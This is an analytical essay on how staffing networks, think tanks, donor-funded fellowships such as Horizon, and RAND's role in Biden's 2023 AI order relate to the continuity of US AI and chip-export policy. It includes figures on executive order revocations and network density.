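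Lowande and Poznansky's regression without control variables implies a narrower base rate for orders like Trump's 2019 AI order, which was easy to reverse and signed under divided government. If a president of the other party followed, with control of Congress, such an order had about a 20 per cent chance of being revoked in the next term. The chance would have been about 28 per cent if the signer's own party had controlled Congress when the order was signed. The 2019 order's survival under Biden was therefore unremarkable, since about four in five comparable orders survived.

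Recent changes of president have been harsher than that, as the table shows. The first three rows come from *Between Two Fires*. The Biden count comes from *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021), and The Washington Times (2026) counted Trump's revocations of Biden's orders. I have taken the totals for Obama, Trump and Biden from

The executive order counts come from Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year than he did* (2025), and the totals for Clinton and Bush are estimates from their yearly averages.

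| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Period | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 25 of Clinton's | First year, 2001 | 7% |
| Obama | 9 of Bush's | First year, 2009 | 3% |
| Trump | 11 of Obama's | First year, 2017 | 4% |
| Biden | 31 of Trump's 220 | First three weeks, 2021 | 14% |
| Trump | 104 of Biden's 162 | First year, 2025 | 64% |

(The Washington Times printed 62 per cent for the last row, but 104 of 162 is 64.)

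Before 2025, new presidents typically reversed few existing orders. James Pfiffner and Josh Lee counted reversals in new presidents' first 30 days, according to the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017). Nine presidents reversed three orders or fewer, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. The yearly average differed little after a change of party. Vanderbilt University (2019) reported that a modest share of Trump's 55 first-year orders revoked or amended earlier ones. Studies whose data end in 2013 or 2021 could not have captured the scale of the reversals in 2025.

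An order that Trump inherited from Biden therefore had a chance of surviving the first year nearer 36 per cent than 75. With 36 per cent in the earlier example, an order's survival raises confidence in a network from 50 to about 71 per cent. That is a meaningful change, but survival also raises confidence in any other explanation that predicts it, including the new president's self-interest. Thrower said in the 2021 article, "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it."

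### Career officials after an election

Theories that career officials provide policy continuity depend on those officials staying in government. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, tested this using the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They excluded political appointees and analyzed whether each career employee left in a given year, controlling for age, occupation, agency, local unemployment and other factors.

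The Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career managers, has about 7,000 members. About 7.7 per cent left in an ordinary year and 9.3 per cent in a president's first year, a difference of roughly 110 people. Departures also rose at agencies whose missions clashed with the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican, especially in the first three years. They were highest at clashing agencies that the president also cared little about, where about 26 per cent of senior managers left over three years that included a change of president, against a baseline of about 20 per cent.

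Elections had little effect on whether lower-ranking staff left. Experienced staff just below the top rank were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because their bosses' departures opened up promotions.

Even in the worst case, about three quarters of senior career managers were still in government three years later. Ordinary turnover among career staff is too small to explain why most of a predecessor's contested orders do not last. Turnover could still matter in a small office where two or three people have the technical knowledge, and a government-wide average would hide that effect. The data exclude the Defense Department and classified posts, and they end long before the staff losses at BIS in 2025.

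### The missing personnel variable

None of these studies of how long orders last records who drafted an order, where that person went afterwards, or whether they came back. Bolton and colleagues try to explain staff departures, but they do not track what happened to policies when people left.

In "Personnel Is Policy" (2026), Bellodi, Morelli, Spenkuch and colleagues matched the officials in charge of federal rules to voter registration records. Rules took longer when the officials' party differed from the president's, and opponents were more likely to challenge them in court. In an earlier version covering 1997 to 2023, the average chance of a court challenge to a major rule was 25 per cent, and it was 7 to 9 percentage points lower if all the officials shared the president's party. Courts can strike down rules, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to linking staff with whether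 a policy lasts. Agencies nevertheless chose officials mainly for their expertise, and party made almost no difference to who got the job.

Feinstein and Wood (2023) found that agencies whose appointees and civil servants were further apart politically wrote fewer and shorter rules and took longer over them, but finished as large a share of the rules they proposed. Bednar (2025) used more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings to argue that presidents often lack the staff to carry out their agendas. This suggests that an old rule can stay because the new administration has too few people to replace it, a kind of continuity the personnel hypothesis doesn't account for.

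Two papers describe how a policy can last without its drafters returning to government. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou explain that an appointee can delegate legal powers to career officials who share the appointee's views, and that a later administration may find this hard to reverse. *Persistent Unilateral Action* gives a rival account, using a mathematical model in which a president's order lasts if it sets off a feedback loop that softens the opposition of interest groups.

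Without a variable for returning staff, the personnel hypothesis remains untested, and adding one would be difficult. Political appointees usually return when their own party does, so a model that includes the president's party already captures much of any effect of their return. Thrower's most robust finding, that presidents undo the work of predecessors they disagree with, could partly reflect a change of staff. *Between Two Fires* also adjusts for each president individually, which removes the effect of anything an administration's staff had in common. A fair test would have to compare orders within the same administration whose drafters had returned with those whose drafters had not.

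Such a study would also need about 250 orders in each group to reliably detect a rise in survival from 75 to 85 per cent. Only three of the main AI orders since 2019 have faced a change of president.

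## Career counts and network studies of officials

Some researchers collect officials' biographies, look for employers the officials had in common, and ask whether administrations that recruit from the same places pursue the same policies. Most of this work is about foreign policy, but two organisations published counts of former AI officials in 2026.

### How biographies become a network

A researcher first chooses which posts to study, then collects the career history of everyone who held one, usually from official biographies, news reports and government records. Journalists sometimes collect this information too. ProPublica's *Trump Town*, for example, is a public database of Trump appointees, searchable by name, agency or former employer. The researcher then makes a grid with a row for each official and a column for each organisation, and marks where each person has worked. Two officials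 are linked if they have marks in the same column.

A common measure of such a network is its density, the number of links divided by the number of possible links. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so five people can have at most ten. Density ranges from 0, when no two officials share an employer, to 1, when every pair does.

The result of a network study depends heavily on which ties it records. PBS's *These are the people Trump picked for top roles in his administration* sorted Trump's second-term choices by past connections. Five had worked on his campaigns, eight were billionaires, and seven had hosted a television show, worked as a paid contributor to a network or owned a social media company. A researcher who recorded only media work would find a close network of broadcasters at the top of the government. Few people would infer from this that television stations wrote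 the government's policies, but the same unsupported inference is easy to make about think tanks.

A link is also a poor measure of how well two people know each other. Analysts who worked at the RAND Corporation ten years apart get the same link as analysts who shared an office there.

### Thirty officials from each administration

The Dutch political scientists Bastiaan van Apeldoorn and Naná de Graaff used this method to explain American foreign policy after the Cold War, first in *Corporate elite networks and US post-cold war grand strategy* (2012) and then in a 2016 book. They chose 30 top officials from each of the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations. *American Grand Strategy and Corporate Elite Networks* (Takase 2017), a review of the book, lists the posts. They include the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, the CIA director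 and White House economic advisers, plus five other influential policymakers for each president.

Eighty-seven people filled these places, so hardly anyone held a top post under two of the three presidents. But 12 of Clinton's officials, 22 of Bush's and 17 of Obama's had held some office under another president. People who return to government therefore often come back at a higher rank, which a comparison of cabinet lists would not show.

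The think tank totals come from AALEP's *Grand Strategy Makers (GSMs) in the U.S. Presidency*, an unsigned and openly hostile summary of the research, posted on a lobbyists' website. It counts 26 officials with senior ties to at least one think tank or similar body under Clinton, 22 under Bush and 25 under Obama, or between 73 and 87 per cent. Its figures for corporate ties match those in the published research, which is some reason to trust the rest.

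These ties are looser than the word "career" suggests. Takase reports that 35 of the 87 officials had ties to the Council on Foreign Relations, the most common tie, followed by the Trilateral Commission with 15 and the Aspen Institute with 12. The Council has thousands of members, many of whom have never worked there. The count also includes the Bilderberg Conference, a private annual meeting. An official could therefore have such a tie without having written any policy research.

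Corporate ties were nearly as common. De Graaff and van Apeldoorn (2018) report in *US–China relations and the liberal world order* that 18 of Clinton's officials, 21 of Bush's and 23 of Obama's had held senior corporate positions before taking office. After leaving, 22 of Clinton's and 21 of Bush's took such positions, compared with 7 of Obama's. The last figure is low because they published it in 2016, when Obama was still president.

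### What the authors infer about continuity

Van Apeldoorn and de Graaff argue that all three presidents shared a basic aim, which they call the "Open Door", of keeping foreign markets open to American companies under US-led rules. They think this aim lasted because successive officials came from the same world of large international companies and the think tanks those companies fund. They attribute differences in method partly to the think tanks each team came from, and partly to world events and what the previous administration left behind.

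Bush's team is their best example of a difference in method. Ten of its members had taken part in the Project for the New American Century, a think tank that had called for greater American influence in the Middle East, including Iraq, and for more reliance on military force. The administration invaded Iraq in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001. Kingdon's account, in which a crisis creates an opening for an existing proposal, therefore fits the case as well as a simple story about staff does. Bush also had the most officials with experience under another president, yet his foreign policy relied more on force than Clinton's or Obama's, so experienced staff evidently do not guarantee that a government will keep the same methods.

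The explanation for the shared aim is harder to test. Most officials in all three administrations had think tank ties, so there is no administration without such ties to compare them with. Anything else that stayed constant from 1993 to 2017, such as the size of the American economy or the lobbying of exporters, could explain the continuity equally well. The study traces the Open Door to the end of the nineteenth century, before the Council on Foreign Relations, the Aspen Institute or the Trilateral Commission existed, so those bodies may have helped preserve the aim but cannot have created it.

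The aim is also defined so broadly that continuity is easy to find. De Graaff and van Apeldoorn describe policy towards China from Clinton to Obama as "engagement" with insurance, in which the United States drew China into the world economy while keeping troops and allies nearby in case that went wrong. This description fits both Bush's support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization and Obama's Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that left China out.

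### Trump's first team and Biden's return

In *The transnationalist US foreign-policy elite in exile?* (2019), de Graaff and van Apeldoorn applied the same method to Trump, his cabinet and his White House advisers in his first administration. They found some strong continuities with earlier teams, but Trump's people had fewer previous political affiliations, ties to a different kind of company, and a "disconnect" from the think tanks that had been central before.

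The size of that disconnect is hard to judge. In *Trump and the Remaking of American Grand Strategy*, a review of the book, co-written by Jaša Veselinovič, that developed the comparison, Escalera Contreras (2024) points out that the book uses the network only as a drawing and calculates nothing from it. He also objects that the book never examines who funded the think tanks, although its argument depends on a connection between think tanks and big business.

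Staff and policy both changed in 2017, which is consistent with the personnel hypothesis. But the selection objection applies here too, because Trump had promised to break with the foreign policy establishment before he hired anyone.

Staff moves alone do not easily explain policy under Biden. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks non-profits, described think tanks as a common landing place for Obama's officials during Trump's first term and noted that many had returned to government. Axios' *Biden's shadow diplomats sweep back to power* (2021) named the Center for New American Security and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace among the think tanks that had employed senior Biden officials. If this network had carried the Open Door policy, the policy should have returned with it. Yet van Apeldoorn, Veselinovič and de Graaff (2023), in *Trump and the Remaking of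 American Grand Strategy*, concluded that Biden "doubled down" on some of Trump's economic nationalism, which they attributed to changed conditions at home and abroad and to a crisis in the established elite's power.

The officials may have changed their minds while they were out of office, so that the network survived without its ideas. The study did not cover Biden's cabinet, so its data cannot settle this. Either way, a count of think tank ties does not show what people with those ties will do. According to the study, officials from this network spent two decades drawing China into the world economy. Several of the people behind the 2022 chip controls also came from think tanks, but they set out to cut China off from part of that economy.

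Parmar had expected elite knowledge networks to contain or reverse Trump's "America First" policies, according to City, University of London's *Elite knowledge networks are preventing Donald Trump from disrupting the liberal world*. Van Apeldoorn and colleagues concluded that Trump had broken with the old strategy, probably for good. Biden's record on trade fits their view better than Parmar's.

By Trump's second term, the "disconnect" no longer held. Ifri (2025), a French think tank, reported that many of his officials came from newer American think tanks hostile to the liberal international order and to Washington elites. A study that looked only for ties to the Council on Foreign Relations and similar organizations would miss these officials or record them as outsiders.

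### Counts of former AI officials

Lists of 30 top officials include few of the people who worked on AI policy, because most of them held lower-level jobs. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that monitors officials' ties to business, has published the largest count of them. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials at AI companies on 3 August 2026. Staff searched for people who had worked in Biden's executive branch and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked each career against professional biographies and government records.

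The group defined AI companies broadly, counting chip makers, defence contractors, trade associations, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI, as well as the developers of AI models. Nine days later the total had passed 100, according to Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir 3, and other employers had hired the rest, about half of the list.

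The group says it made the list because it wants a future Democratic president not to give senior posts to people from AI companies, especially posts in AI policy or procurement. It calls welcoming them back "a major fumble". This aim does not make the names wrong, and the group invites corrections, but it does affect what the number can show. The searches covered only people who had joined AI companies, so the list does not show what share of Biden's officials did so. If all 98 had been political appointees, they would amount to about 2.5 per cent of the roughly 4,000 posts a president fills. Their share of all appointees would be smaller, because several people can hold the same post over four years. Some on the list may not have been appointees. The group accepts that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service may have pushed out officials who had meant to stay.

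The group also assumes that these people are likely to hold power again under the next Democratic president. This is the first half of the personnel hypothesis, and there has been no new Democratic administration since 2021 to test it against. If they do return, many will have spent the years in between at a company. A think tank might have paid them to keep a policy design up to date, but an AI company has its own interest in what the next policy looks like.

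Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) tracked where 27 former chief AI officers, the people responsible for AI in federal agencies, went next. Because the study started from the government job, its count includes people who never joined an AI company. Brookings found that the job mostly reinforced the officers' existing careers and seldom redirected them.

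Travis Hoppe, for example, spent 15 years in federal service, starting as a researcher at the National Institutes of Health, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. He became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked for a time in the White House science office, and is now chief AI officer of the company GroundVue.

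With only 27 people, each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of any share. Still, the post of chief AI officer is a useful case because it has outlasted at least 27 people who held it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, but his budget office kept the chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The purpose changed more than the structure did. Biden's administration set up a council of these officers to coordinate the governance of AI, while Trump's has concentrated on getting agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026).

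### Eleven careers

The table lists the publicly reported careers of eleven people who worked on AI or chip policy in the White House. The fourth column lists jobs they held after leaving government or between two periods in it. Some of these people may have changed jobs since 2025.

| Official | Before | In office | After, or between terms | Served both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office; founding director of CSET | NSC and OSTP under Biden | President of RAND | Yes |
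| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University and CSET | White House adviser on AI under Biden | Johns Hopkins University | No |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC under Obama; Brookings and CSET | NSC under Biden | Anthropic | No |
| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC and Commerce Department under Biden | Institute for Progress, a think tank | No |
| Chris McGuire | State Department; staff of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) | NSC under Biden | Council on Foreign Relations | Yes |
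| Liza Tobin | China specialist in government | NSC under Trump and Biden | Special Competitive Studies Project, a successor to the NSCAI | Yes |
| David Feith | Wall Street Journal | State Department in Trump's first term; NSC in early 2025 | Center for a New American Security, between terms | No |
| Michael Kratsios | Thiel Capital, an investment firm | US chief technology officer in Trump's first term; OSTP director in his second | Scale AI, between terms | No |
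| Dean Ball | Mercatus Center, a think tank | OSTP under Trump in 2025 | Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank | No |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, an investment firm | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency under Trump | Kept his position at Craft Ventures while in office | No |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | White House adviser on AI under Trump | Still in office in December 2025 | No |

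Eight of the eleven worked at a think tank or similar non-profit at some point. The exceptions are Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan, who came from technology and investment firms and served only under Trump. This share doesn't show how common such careers are, because the list was limited to people prominent in AI policy. It would omit, for example, a long-serving official who handled chip licences but had no public profile.

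Only four of the eleven clearly left government for an outside job and later came back, the pattern the personnel hypothesis depends on. Chhabra served Obama and then Biden, and Feith and Kratsios returned under the president they had served before. Of the four, only Matheny left under a president of one party and returned under a president of the other.

Matheny, McGuire and Tobin served presidents of both parties, but none was a political appointee under both. Matheny became head of IARPA under Obama and stayed for more than a year after Trump took office. McGuire was a career official at the State Department, and Tobin was a government China specialist who remained on the NSC staff when Biden replaced Trump. People in jobs like these can carry knowledge from one administration to the next without a think tank's involvement.

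Turnover also affects continuity within one presidency. In October 2026, Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A career table that stopped in 2025 would still list Sacks, previously the best-known holder of that role, as the person in charge.

### A network with a density of 0.7

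Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire all worked on chip policy under Biden. The first four had been at CSET, and four people form six pairs, so CSET alone supplies six links. Matheny was also a member of the NSCAI, and McGuire worked on its staff. Counting that as a link gives seven out of ten possible pairs:

density = 7 / (5 × 4 / 2) = 7 / 10 = 0.7

This looks like a very close group, but the density depends on which links and people are counted. If a shared commission does not count as a link, the density falls to 0.6. Adding Alan Estevez and Thea Kendler, the two appointees who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, raises the number of possible pairs to 21. Neither had worked at CSET or the NSCAI, so the number of links stays at seven and the density drops to 0.33. The choice of whether to include them could therefore be used to support or deny the claim that a small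 circle wrote the chip controls.

Even an agreed figure would not explain why these people got their jobs. After joining the White House, Matheny may have recommended colleagues he trusted. Or the president's staff may have wanted people who favoured tight controls on chips for China, without considering who knew whom. If both methods picked the same five people, their biographies and network density would be the same in either case.

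The White House could easily end up with such a group by hiring for shared views, without anyone hiring a friend. As an invented example, suppose that only 25 people had the technical knowledge and the right opinions, and that 20 of them had worked at CSET because it was one of the few places that paid people to study the subject. If the White House drew five of the 25 at random, at least four would come from CSET about 75 per cent of the time. If exactly four did, and the fifth had one commission link like McGuire's, the density would again be 0.7.

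The 30-person studies are especially open to this objection because nearly all their posts are senior White House or Senate-confirmed jobs, the two kinds over which presidents have most control, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second term staffing record*. For example, Capital Research Center reported that two former managing directors of the Penn Biden Center, a foreign policy centre named after Biden, had joined his administration. A network based on shared employers would link them to each other, but their links to Biden were probably more important.

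To distinguish between the two accounts, a researcher would need to know who suggested each candidate, who else was on the list and why the White House rejected the others. Officials' published biographies don't include any of this.

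## Records of outside-funded staff and staffing programmes

Biographies show that Matheny and Buchanan both worked at CSET, but not how Buchanan reached the White House. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and reported in April 2026, show that Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought him in while serving in senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, came on an IPA assignment to help the administration write its AI policy. At least one connection in the small network behind Biden's AI policy therefore came from Matheny recruiting a former colleague. The newspaper did not report whether he considered anyone else.

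### Who paid for Buchanan's time

The Examiner's case for a conflict of interest starts with Open Philanthropy, which paid for almost all of CSET's work. The foundation is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan then helped design the chip controls on China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep such controls.

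These steps are well documented, but the idea that the donor's interests shaped the controls is an inference. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his White House work. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the think tank where he studied the subject, which is a less direct kind of influence. The evidence that Anthropic wanted the controls also dates from more than two years after Biden's officials issued the first of them.

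Open Philanthropy promised CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which the article reported as income, though the money arrived over a longer period. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records $55 million over five years to launch the think tank. In August 2021, five months after Matheny had moved to the White House, Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million over three years. CSET expected more than $100 million in total from 2019 to 2025.

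The article also reported that the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". The Commerce Department had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It kept the 2022 and 2023 controls on China, although Trump's officials loosened them for some chips in January 2026. The article's wording wrongly suggests that Buchanan's policy ended after he left.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed the law and ethics rules, and taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. The Examiner accepted that his ties to CSET did not prove that its donors dictated his opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The selection objection therefore applies to donors as well as presidents.

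### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies about their AI staff. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he questioned how agencies had kept up with Biden's 2023 order, which gave them more than 100 tasks. The White House had reported in April 2024 that they had finished every task due within 180 days and had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suggested that staff on IPA assignments had done the rest of the work. He endorsed critics' concern that such people shape policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

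The small number of hires does not establish this, because Cruz's letter mentions other ways to get the work done, such as pausing projects or giving existing staff extra duties. His evidence that donors were paying fellows came from newspapers, including a New York Post report that Moskovitz paid the salaries of fellows at the NSC, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He also named two officials who had worked at AI companies, Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute (OpenAI) and Tantum Collins of the NSC (Google DeepMind), but did not allege that the companies were still paying them.

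Cruz asked for the name, job and written agreement of everyone at the Commerce Department on an IPA assignment or in a similar programme. His committee's staff had already asked the department about this and received no response. An outsider could not easily have compiled the list, because there is no reliable central record. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), GAO had told Congress two years earlier that OPM did not know how often agencies used the IPA programme. The public therefore has no count of the outside-funded staff who worked on the 2023 order.

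*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) relayed Politico's finding that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of OSTP's chief of staff, Marc Aidinoff, while he worked there. It had similar arrangements for other OSTP staff. This earlier case differs from Buchanan's because a private donor paid for work inside the White House.

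The press release about the letters, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, accused the administration of possibly using the IPA to hire "Big Tech AI employees". But the IPA lets universities and non-profits lend staff, and does not let technology companies do so. Cruz's concern makes sense only if a company's investor funds a non-profit, the non-profit lends a fellow, and the fellow serves the company's interests. The last step is the hardest to document. Later that year, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether a British non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

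### The Horizon fellowships

Much of Cruz's case rested on Politico's 2023 reporting about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, described its fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks. They and the host offices then choose each other, and Horizon pays the fellows for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023, which Zwetsloot said was far below what technology companies offered.

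Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, counted more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy was funding through Horizon. They worked in congressional offices, at think tanks, and at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Three senators leading Congress's work on AI each had one of these fellows. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

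The critics Bordelon quoted made two different complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the payments. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the ideas. She feared that attention to AI as a threat to human survival would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. A fellowship could raise the first problem without the second if the fellow disagreed with the funder.

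Zwetsloot replied that the programme was not meant to pursue particular policy goals, and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular congressional offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He called the suggestion of financial motives "misguided" and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies most.

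Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship, last updated in August 2022, that complicates these replies. In it, the foundation said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The foundation evidently hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, but the document does not show that it rejected anyone else.

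There is less evidence that fellows changed any policy. Bordelon reported that photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. He also reported that Open Philanthropy expected fellows to help draft legislation, according to its website, but he did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Democrats then controlled, had hosted a fellow and later hired that person.

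Some retellings were stronger than Bordelon's original report. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence, although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

The programme may matter for continuity because its fellows stay in policy work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends donating to Horizon, reported that it had placed more than 50 people and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had remained in policy or public service. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described a data scientist who, after studying export controls at BIS during the fellowship, received an offer to keep working in government.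 A temporary, donor-funded placement can lead to a career post, which does not end when a president leaves.

Horizon's placements are also less partisan than the controversy suggests. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. One host was Jim Banks, a Republican senator who in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it. A recent call for applicants from the Horizon Institute for Public Service uses "Department of War", Trump's 2025 name for the Pentagon, so the programme was still recruiting after the change of president.

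### RAND and the 2023 order

RAND's part in Biden's order is the best-documented case of a think tank supplying text to the White House, though the text is not public. Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the Biden White House, became a senior information scientist at RAND. In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that Alstott and other RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts. According to a letter from Cruz to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), they had worked mainly on section 4, which contained the reporting duties for developers of the largest models.

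According to the Examiner's article on Horizon, Matheny told a RAND staff meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about a recording of a meeting at which other RAND staff worried that the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear catastrophes caused by AI, and Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with it.

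RAND never denied contributing. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), described sharing research and expertise with policymakers as RAND's ordinary job. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* reported a RAND spokesperson's statement that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had given technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Both statements can be true if Matheny left the work to his staff. It is still disputed whether those staff supplied analysis, a few recommendations, or most of the wording of section 4.

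Open Philanthropy gave the funding in two gifts, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The first, $5.5 million in April 2023, was for policy training and a research fund. The second, $10.5 million in October, was partly for a new centre on China. Only the April gift came early enough to have paid for much of the drafting. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that members of the House later warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, about the scientific quality of AI safety research when NIST planned to work with RAND.

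Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Biden signed the order only 41 days later, and by then the White House had been working on AI policy for months. Alstott may have persuaded the White House, or he may have told Congress about ideas he already knew were in the draft.

Alstott and Matheny also failed to get the licensing of advanced AI that they wanted. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and asked them to keep it off the internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to get licences to build them. This is weak evidence against RAND's influence, because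 a president would probably have needed a new statute to impose such licences.

RAND also competed for influence with staff inside the White House. Politico's *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* credits Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, with leading the order's creation. AI was on a handwritten list of technology problems that Reed gave a colleague in early 2021, more than a year before Matheny went to RAND. In 2023 Reed chaired meetings on AI three times a week with the heads of other White House offices. He worried most about scams and cloned voices, and the order included standards for labelling AI-generated content.

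Reed fits the personnel hypothesis better than Alstott does. He had worked for Clinton and then for Vice President Biden. After leaving the Obama White House he advised Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, and he returned to government with Biden in 2021. The profile relies heavily on Reed and his allies, and Matheny was promoting RAND's work to its own staff, so each account probably exaggerates its subject's role.

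In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the executive order on AI and urged Congress to consider more lasting legislation. Trump revoked the order nine months later.

### Staffing programmes on the right

Conservatives have also built staffing programmes, some of which openly choose people for their opinions. In 2022 the Heritage Foundation, which had sent Reagan a book and résumés, started Project 2025 to prepare for the next Republican president. It produced a policy book, *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), a database of possible appointees, online training and a plan for the first 180 days. The database questionnaire included questions about applicants' political views, whereas Horizon denies screening for beliefs.

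Trump disowned Project 2025 during the 2024 campaign, yet at least three people who wrote chapters of its book took office in 2025. Russell Vought, who wrote about the president's staff, became budget director. Brendan Carr, who wrote about telecommunications, became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Peter Navarro, who wrote about trade, became a White House adviser. All three had held posts in Trump's first term, so he did not need the project's personnel database to find them. The number of junior staff hired through the database is harder to establish, because its entries are private and appointees do not list it on their résumés as they would a former employer.

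The book did contain AI proposals. Carr's chapter called for a plan to stop American companies from helping China's AI industry, including by giving it access to cloud computing. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips has a similar aim, but Carr's agency does not write export rules. The idea was also common to both parties, as Biden's 2023 order had already told the Commerce Department to seek information about foreign customers of American cloud companies. Vought had more direct power over AI policy because his office issued the April 2025 guidance on federal use of AI.

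The America First Policy Institute had more alumni at the top of the administration. At least six people who had held positions there took cabinet or cabinet-level posts under Trump in 2025: Brooke Rollins, Linda McMahon, Pam Bondi, Scott Turner, Lee Zeldin and John Ratcliffe. None of them ran a department that led on AI policy, so this count reflects the think tank's general standing more than its influence on AI.

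The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that Trump allies connected with the institute had drafted an executive order on AI. The draft proposed a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, a review of burdensome regulations, and industry-led bodies to evaluate AI models. The institute said the draft was not its official position. Trump's January 2025 order also directed officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order. But Republicans had already promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, and almost any Republican adviser would have suggested the same review.

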